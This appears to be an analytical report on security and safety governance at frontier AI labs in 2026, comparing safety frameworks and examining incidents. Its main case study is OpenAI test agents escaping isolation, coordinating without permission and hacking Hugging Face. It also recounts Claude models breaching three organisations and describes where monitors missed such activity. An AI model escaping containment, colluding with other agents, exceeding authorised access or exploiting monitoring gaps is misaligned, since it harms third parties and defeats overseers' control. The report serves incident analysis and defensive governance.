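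| Attackers excluded | Under ASL-3: sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, states using new targeted methods | No list comparable to Anthropic's | At level 2, insiders and organised groups, if RAND's definitions apply |
| If protection falls short | A duty to delay only for "highly capable" models, in two competitive situations | No release of a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk | Conditions for halting release and development; level 4 depends on the whole field |

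OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. So all three policies make at least some protections depend on what competitors do. This is a questionable basis for weight security, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a developer's own weights harder to steal, even if it may make that developer's caution less useful to the world.

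### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in cybersecurity for Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical threshold. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI announced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

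OpenAI set out more of these requirements on 18 August. Any work that ran untrusted code, including code written by a model, needed a stronger sandbox. Engineers had to arrange the network so that breaking into one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. They also removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and cut back permanent access rights. Astra and all cybersecurity work had to meet the strictest version of the rules.

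OpenAI also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alerted the safety, security and research teams. If those teams could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

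On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to approved systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first so that the new security rules would delay it as little as possible. The company said the requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is its own account, but the paused projects suggest that the requirements were enforced. A separate pause in training followed the attack on Hugging Face.

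The timing also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's forecasting. The company's framework requires extra safeguards for models that have reached the Critical threshold and for those OpenAI forecasts will reach it. If the forecasts had worked as intended, the controls would have been ready before the test results arrived. Instead, OpenAI had to stop work while it built them, and until 7 August Astra had run at least partly under weaker protection than the company considered right for it.

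By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. Under its definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, including the most severe, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports several tests of these abilities:

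- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve building attacks from known flaws.
- OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.
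- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had considered both whether people could misuse the model to cause severe harm and whether the model could cause such harm through actions nobody had authorised. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as filters and account checks, would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent.

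OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving the models extremely hard hacking tasks and the tempting shortcut of attacking the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident, and Astra may not behave as well when faced with a temptation the company did not foresee.

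OpenAI also withheld the most advanced cyber functions from most users. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by defenders approved through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at launch.

All these measures depend on people reaching Astra through OpenAI. A thief with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing and would not need a place in Daybreak Blue. Yet OpenAI's announcement on 1 September did not list weight theft among the ways Astra could cause severe harm. OpenAI had promised stronger weight protection on 7 August and may well have delivered it, but it did not name the attackers that protection was meant to stop. Its public case for release therefore leaves out the risk that would defeat all the other safeguards at once. OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret,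 but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard shows that a developer can at least name the attackers.

OpenAI appears to have cleared Astra under the 2025 framework, before finishing the revision it had expected to make by then. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. On 18 November, the company published a separate document on managing risk from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes that document in detail.

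The document divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The review before internal use is important because a model used by staff can reach the internet, company messages, source code and internal infrastructure. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, but apparently does not have to.

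### When the developer judges itself

The developers can change the thresholds as well as the security standards. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. The July change covers the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress, and level progress gives little sign of that. The reasoning is sensible, and Anthropic published it, but the change also makes it harder to reach the "highly capable" label and trigger the remaining duties to delay that come with it.

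A developer can also be vague about how strong its evidence must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary that seems to concern the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but two executives could both honestly sign a statement that it has done so, even if one would accept a 1 percent chance that the safeguards fail and the other would insist on far less.

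Outside review could limit this discretion, but at Anthropic it may come after the decision. The company's Risk Reports assess its models and their protections, and it publishes them every three to six months, not with every release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust. An outside reviewer receives it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for public comments within another 30 days. Customers could use a model for months before a reviewer found a weakness in its security. Anthropic does publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it writes that analysis itself.

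Anthropic must commission a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. These rules help protect the reviewers' independence. A separate yearly third-party review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so a well-documented decision to accept weak security could pass.

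Employees may be in a better position to object early. Anthropic gives the complete reports to at least 200 of them and lets staff report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Until July, it had promised the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It restricted access because some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share widely, but this left fewer people able to check the company's judgment.

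OpenAI promised to involve government agencies and selected AI safety organisations in testing Astra before release. The wider public had to wait for the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, which OpenAI planned to publish at launch, after it had already declared the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Shared rules would make it harder for one company to loosen its own standard, and would weaken the argument that caution only puts a developer behind its competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not decided where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass.

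## Processes and staff that safety and security share

Before executives can judge a model's protections, safety and security staff must work together to give researchers access to the weights, build the test environments, and monitor what the model does there. In its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, and alignment, and expects many of these goals to need people from across the company.

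The table lists six shared processes. Developers publish little about which team does what, so some entries are inferences from each team's expertise.

| Process | What safety contributes | What security contributes | Who owns the result | Where the handover fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | The reasons researchers need access; a judgment of how dangerous the model is | Permissions, storage and logs | Security | Nobody has a complete list of copies |
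| Test environments | The tasks, and the case for switching safeguards off | Isolation from the internet and the company network | Often unclear | Researchers change a tool without telling security |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Knowledge of how a misbehaving model reasons | Network and login alerts; staff on call | At OpenAI, safety, security and research together since August 2026 | Monitors miss some kinds of work, or each team sees half of an event |
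| Red-teaming | Attacks on the model | Attacks on the company | Whoever runs the system with the flaw | A flaw has no clear owner |
| Incident response | An explanation of the model's behaviour | Containment and investigation | Usually security at first | A warning stops before it reaches the people who decide |
| Risk assessment | Measurements of what the model can do | Evidence that the protections will hold | Senior executives | Security prepares for a weaker model than the one it has to contain |

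The Hugging Face incident strained most of these processes at once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment, cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main sources are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report, both published on 26 August.

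METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to investigate, and they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on what the agents did in the week of the attack. Its scope did not include OpenAI's handling of the incident, its planned remedies or the earlier warning signs in training, so almost all the evidence about OpenAI's organisational failures comes from OpenAI itself. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

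### Access to the weights

Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the internal research model that did most of the damage, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Limiting the number of users is good practice by the usual standard of weight security, but it did not limit what the model could reach. Wijk and colleagues reported that on 8 July OpenAI began tests that launched tens of thousands of agents, some of them running on this model. A security team that counts only human users would have missed nearly all of the activity.

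The response also showed how hard it is to keep track of a model's copies. OpenAI shut down all known work on that family of models by 23 July and locked down the weights. According to the technical report, the company then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after tracing the attack to its own agents.

In 2024, RAND advised developers to gather their copies of model weights in a few monitored places. Security staff can't do this alone, because researchers create new versions as they train and experiment. Unless researchers record each version and what it can do, the security team won't know which files to lock away in an emergency.

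Anthropic has since cut back permanent access to systems that hold weights and customer data, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. OpenAI has encrypted the internal model and withdrawn it from general research use.

### Who owned the test environment, and who reviewed it

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. That is a reasonable way to test, but it makes protection depend almost entirely on isolating the environment. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. So when the test's designers chose to remove the safeguards, they greatly increased the demands on the people securing it.

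Someone with authority over both safety and security should have weighed that trade-off. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI does not identify the team that owned the environment or the person who accepted the risk. Researchers ran the test and other staff answered the alerts, but that does not show who had the authority to block it.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the environment beforehand, but three people told Reuters that researchers' changes did not always get a security check. Both accounts could be true, since a test wouldn't cover changes made afterwards. Reuters' sources did not connect such changes to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI makes a similar general point in its technical report, attributing many accidental gaps to several unrelated changes over days or weeks, or to people who lack the security background to see what a change will do.

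In the statement NDTV reported, OpenAI said it now reviews these tools regularly, but did not say how often or whether a reviewer can block a change.

The timing of reviews matters as much as their frequency. In StaffEng's *A look inside an engineering team @OpenAI with Dylan Vassallo*, an OpenAI engineer describes adding a security review when an internal tool spreads from one team to the whole company. He was discussing internal tools in general, and this is sensible for most of them because a flaw in a little-used tool does little harm. But a test environment may never have more than one team of users, and the model being tested in it can be the most capable attacker at the company. For test environments, the trigger for a review should be the model that will run inside.

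### Who watched the agents

Developers can monitor their agents with conventional security tools, which record network connections, logins and changes to systems. They can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, for signs of cheating or deception. The first method depends on security expertise and the second mainly on safety research.

OpenAI had both, but it had focused its chain-of-thought monitors on the work it considered most dangerous, which was its largest training runs and the internal use of its best models. The monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests in this incident. The researchers running the tests therefore got no warning that their agents had gone beyond them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

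OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring partly by using what it learned from the incident. An earlier page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test. In June, staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of activity and let the test continue.

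OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, introduced in August, deals with that second problem. Responders now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as in June. But OpenAI also has up to 30 minutes to send the alert after its system flags the activity, so an agent might have an hour before anyone intervenes. The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

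Anthropic has built a quicker system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that resembles an escape attempt, and ends the task before alerting a person, according to Fortune (2026). Such a system will presumably interrupt some harmless experiments, but a junior engineer on a night shift doesn't have to decide whether to halt a senior researcher's work.

Models also do some of the monitoring. Brockman wrote in August that models at OpenAI now sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. This gives the security team another reason to depend on safety research. Security staff need to know whether a model can overlook or play down another model's misconduct, and researchers who study how models deceive are best able to tell them.

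### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's two accounts allow a fairly exact reconstruction of how the warnings travelled.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating and using the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test and to messages between agents | They advised that the test need not stop |
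| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its part in the attack public | It began briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee regularly on the new controls |

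The May warning is the clearest failure of communication between teams. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the activity worked on safety, research or security, but its observation didn't reach the people who needed it six weeks later.

The June failure is harder to blame on the divide between safety and security. The on-call staff had connected the suspicious activity with messages passing between agents. Eight days later, according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had a way to communicate, or grasp why it mattered. If the on-call staff reported to those leaders, as seems likely, the information was not passed up a single chain of command. A joint safety and security department could have made the same mistake.

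The decision to restart on 7 July was the last good opportunity to prevent the attack. The security team had responded much as it would to any intrusion, by closing the known route, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the damaged service. A safety researcher might also have asked why agents with separate tasks were helping one another, and whether they would try again. OpenAI has acknowledged that the implications for containment and alignment "were not yet understood". It has not said who approved the restart, or whether anyone from the safety teams took part.

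OpenAI is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Much of this was still a plan in August, but in making it OpenAI conceded that these powers had been unclear. OpenAI's explanation was that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

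People disagree about what kind of failure this was. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI treats it as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) put more weight on monitoring and governance, and thought OpenAI's report left open what governance the industry should adopt. The diagnosis matters because OpenAI should spend more on training if the main fault lay in the model, but needs better on-call staff with clearer powers if it lay in the response.

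The model's behaviour was plainly misaligned, but the advisers have the stronger argument about prevention, because OpenAI had three warnings before the attack and acting fully on any one of them might have prevented it. Training can make a model less likely to misbehave, but nobody can yet guarantee that it never will, so the response has to work even when training fails.

OpenAI's own descriptions also changed as more information came out. Its first announcement, on 21 July, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). The team did raise the alarm on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, and the May and June warnings emerged only later. The first announcement therefore made OpenAI's detection look better than it was.

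### Red-teaming and the ownership of flaws

Red-teaming used to be mostly split between safety testers, who attacked the model, for instance by trying to trick it into giving dangerous advice, and security testers, who attacked the company's networks and buildings. Now that models can hack, a developer's own model may be the most useful tool for testing the security of its network. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to probe its research systems continuously. Security staff know which systems to test, but they need safety staff to tell them what the attacking model might do if it strays from its target.

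Outsiders have also found gaps. The security firm Hacktron AI told Reuters that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into some internal systems. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic described the exposed data as some business contacts and basic user account records.

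OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "code red" in which staff from the company's Security, Applied and Research groups searched more than 100 service areas for weaknesses. At first, employees had to work out by hand which team was responsible for each flaw. OpenAI then had its models do much of the matching, and teams eventually accepted 90.6 percent of the assignments. The company also found that some fixes were in its code but had not yet reached all the machines that needed them.

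### Risk assessment

Security staff rely on safety tests to know how strong an attacker they must contain. Brockman has admitted that OpenAI underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability. According to the technical report, the environment's controls were a balance based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The security team had apparently designed those controls for a weaker attacker.

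Better communication would only partly solve this, because the security team has to build the environment for a capability test before the safety team can find out what the model can do. The sensible course is to assume that a new model is considerably more capable than the last one measured. This precaution costs money, slows research and often proves unnecessary, so a security team needs support from senior management to insist on it.

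The risk assessment should also cover the tasks themselves. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have no solution. Tasks from this group made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI concluded that agents used increasingly risky methods as they kept trying to solve apparently impossible tasks. A safety researcher choosing test tasks may not think of an unsolvable one as a security hazard, and a security engineer would probably never see the list of tasks.

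Tests before release can also miss behaviour that appears only in long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic likewise found that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the incidents it disclosed that month. It has since added a hacking exercise, deliberately broken so that it has no permitted solution, to test whether a model will stop or break the rules.

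### When an outside firm runs the test

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems at three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had partnered with a firm called Irregular on the tests and had supplied the models without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment".

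That arrangement splits responsibility awkwardly, because the contractor controls the isolation while the developer knows the model and decides which safeguards to remove. Anthropic said publicly that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. This is the right principle, because a developer that could blame a contractor would have less reason to check the contractor's work.

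Anthropic's monitoring deserves a harsher judgment. The earliest incident took place in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic, it stopped all cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The evidence had been in the records all along. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argued in a letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office is a critic of Anthropic, but the dates support its argument.

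The arrangement was different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. No misconfiguration was involved. The institute had set the boundaries, and it reported the breach itself on 4 August.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release. The brief mention doesn't establish who ran the test environment.

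Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep these models off the internet by default, check the isolation before every test, define what the model may attack, and monitor it throughout. Anthropic still needs someone to read the results and confirm that the contractor followed these rules. The Decoder reported that METR has asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. A shared log would be especially useful with contractors, because a firm that tests models for several developers could repeat the same mistake with each.

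### Engineers on loan from product teams

Both companies have taken many of the people for this work from product teams. In August, Sottiaux moved production engineers at OpenAI to security work, a quarter of the company's total according to one unnamed person in Reuters' report. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moved | A quarter of production engineers; total unknown | About 150 product engineers |
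| Source | One unnamed person | The company |
| Start | August 2026 | April 2026 |
| New work | Security infrastructure | Security, reliability and privacy |
| Length of the move | Unknown | Temporary, by one account; no end date |

OpenAI's code red involved more than 250 people, but the company has not said whether they included the quarter that Sottiaux moved, so readers cannot work out the size of one group from the other. When Reuters asked for comment in November, OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint", which suggests that it repeatedly borrows staff for short periods. It may also have hired permanent staff.

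Anthropic's figure of 150 engineers is firmer, but sources describe the move differently. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams. eSecurity Planet describes them as temporarily redirected during an earlier push, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* calls them seconded. Fortune reported that the move began in April, well before Anthropic discovered its incidents in July, so it can't have been a response to them. Some of the 150 went to the reliability and privacy teams, whose work may have little to do with protecting weights.

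These figures don't include a budget or the size of a permanent security team, so 150 engineers could be a doubling of the team or a modest addition. OpenAI has given a figure for only one running cost, the extra computing its monitors need.

Unlike new security hires, product engineers know the company's systems and can repair them directly, which probably helps explain how OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day of its code red. Whether they also strengthen the security team depends on who sets their tasks and who can call them back to product work.

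At OpenAI, the reported facts point to Sottiaux on both counts, since he reassigned the engineers and runs the initiative to secure internal systems. Stuckey, the CISO, gains their labour but may not have authority over them. One advantage of this arrangement is that the executive who runs product development can order a repair, whereas a security team that reports a flaw to a product team may wait months for one. But the same executive can move the engineers back when a launch falls behind. OpenAI told staff that the code red took precedence over everything except "critical business operations", and an executive who may decide what is critical can make an exception for a release. On the available evidence, the loan of engineers has added to OpenAI's capacity for security work while leaving control of that work largely with a product manager.

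Anthropic's engineers may be more independent. If they joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, as Axios reported, the heads of those teams presumably direct their work. But an engineer who expects to return to a product job may still hesitate to obstruct their future manager. When the engineers go back, the permanent staff will have to maintain everything they built, including the monitors and isolated test environments that must be updated for each new model.

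## Where secrecy and safety research conflict

Security staff protect information partly by reducing the number of people who can see it, because an attacker can bribe, trick or impersonate anyone with access. Safety research often requires wider access. A researcher who suspects that a new model deceives its overseers may need its code, its weights and other teams' test results. An outside evaluator can't confirm a developer's claims without seeing the evidence for them, and an employee who thinks the company is making a mistake needs accurate information to argue against it.

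Some people want both stronger security and more safety work. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI, left in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company's priorities. He wanted more work on security and confidentiality as well as on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Safety researchers have good reason to fear theft, and they disagree with security staff mainly about who needs access to which information.

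### What each control costs

Developers publish no measurements of what secrecy costs their safety research, so the costs in this table are inferences.

| Control | How it protects the company | What it can cost safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | An intruder with one employee's account sees only that employee's projects | Researchers can't spot a danger in a project they can't see |
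| Separate code repositories | A break-in to one repository leaves the others closed | Safety staff must ask permission to check how a team built a model |
| Staff vetting | The company can turn away people with ties to a rival or a foreign state | Hiring slows down, and the company may lose foreign researchers in a small field |
| Monitoring of employees | Investigators can notice unusual copying, searches or contacts | Critics and people who work with outside evaluators may fear attracting suspicion |

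Need-to-know access is a particular problem in research because someone has to decide in advance what each person needs. A researcher looking for an unfamiliar danger often can't name the relevant files until after reading them. Stricter compartments also make it more likely that a warning stays within one team, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. RAND's advice to give fewer people access to weights interferes less with safety research, since most of that work requires using a model, not copying it.

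Vetting mostly examines a person's past, so it can miss someone a rival recruits after they join. Companies therefore also monitor their staff. By early 2024 OpenAI had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" whose tasks included "analyzing anomalous activities", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

### The evidence for tighter secrecy

Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense, which may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights or other critical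 details of its models. If so, someone who copied the shared repository could not run OpenAI's models, but could still learn a good deal about the company's work.

The Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 reached this repository. They started with a malicious image on OpenAI's public developer forum, took less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward.

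The hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had seen only Slack channels available to the whole company. That limited the damage, but it also means a hacker could have read those channels from any employee's account.

Cathedral Systems tested Anthropic's security under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers spent several days trying to break in directly, then set AI agents to work on the business software Anthropic buys for sales and administration. In under 12 hours the agents found routes through it to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to a Washington Post story relayed by Inc. Russia.

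Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code or weights. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security danger and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

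Infobae pointed out that Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, so a frightening report helps it win business. But Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and thought Anthropic could have done much better. OpenAI also seems to have been impressed, since it announced on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would join its next security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

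Two further cases concern insiders. In the first, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October for allegedly planting it. According to the criminal complaint, summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), prosecutors allege that Alfozan was not authorised to attend meetings in the room and that OpenAI's security staff later found a second, similar recorder in his bag. They also allege that he used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive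 meeting room* (Lacsina) reports that OpenAI said it had told the FBI about the discovery and dismissed him. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters. These remain allegations, and the law presumes him innocent.

If the allegations are true, stricter rules for the code repository would not have kept the recorder out of the room, but limits on the internal AI tool might have made the planning harder. Such a tool can weaken need-to-know restrictions even if nobody changes a permission, because employees can use it to find information in seconds without knowing where to look.

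In the other case, San Francisco jurors found former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty in January 2026 of taking thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets for China, according to the Reuters report in NDTV. Ding had worked on software for Google's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he copied material into Apple's note-taking program, converted it to PDF files and uploaded more than 500 files over about a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Ding presumably needed some of this material for his job, so he would still have had access to that part under a need-to-know policy. Monitoring was the more useful control here, but he had been copying files for months before Google confronted him in December 2023.

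Nobody has reported the theft of model weights in any of these cases. The information at risk was code, documents, messages and conversations. The cases are therefore better evidence for protecting everyday information than for tightening weight security. Restrictions on everyday information also hinder safety researchers most, because few of them need a copy of the weights but all of them read documents, join discussions and compare results.

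### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team at OpenAI, wanted tighter secrecy at the company. He titled his 2023 memo on the risk of Chinese infiltration "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and Pavel Izmailov, another researcher who had spent time on a safety team, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo first reported this, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

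Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claims that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to fire him for taking his security concerns to the board, as thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Both explanations could be partly true. He may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone who had not annoyed its leaders. Checking this would require comparing his case with those of other employees who shared similar documents, and OpenAI holds those records.

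### The three researchers dismissed in 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were dismissed after a dispute over how much of a model's reasoning people should be able to read. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, in favour of keeping models' chains of thought open to monitoring. By summer 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps.

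*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI then authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

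Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Greenblatt took part. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Both concerns were legitimate, and OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

On 1 September The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but the company began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

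| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job; disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

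OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. It said Wang's access itself was not the problem. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but has not publicly given details. The researchers deny being The Information's source, and so does Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected, according to Balesni. No independent finding has settled the matter.

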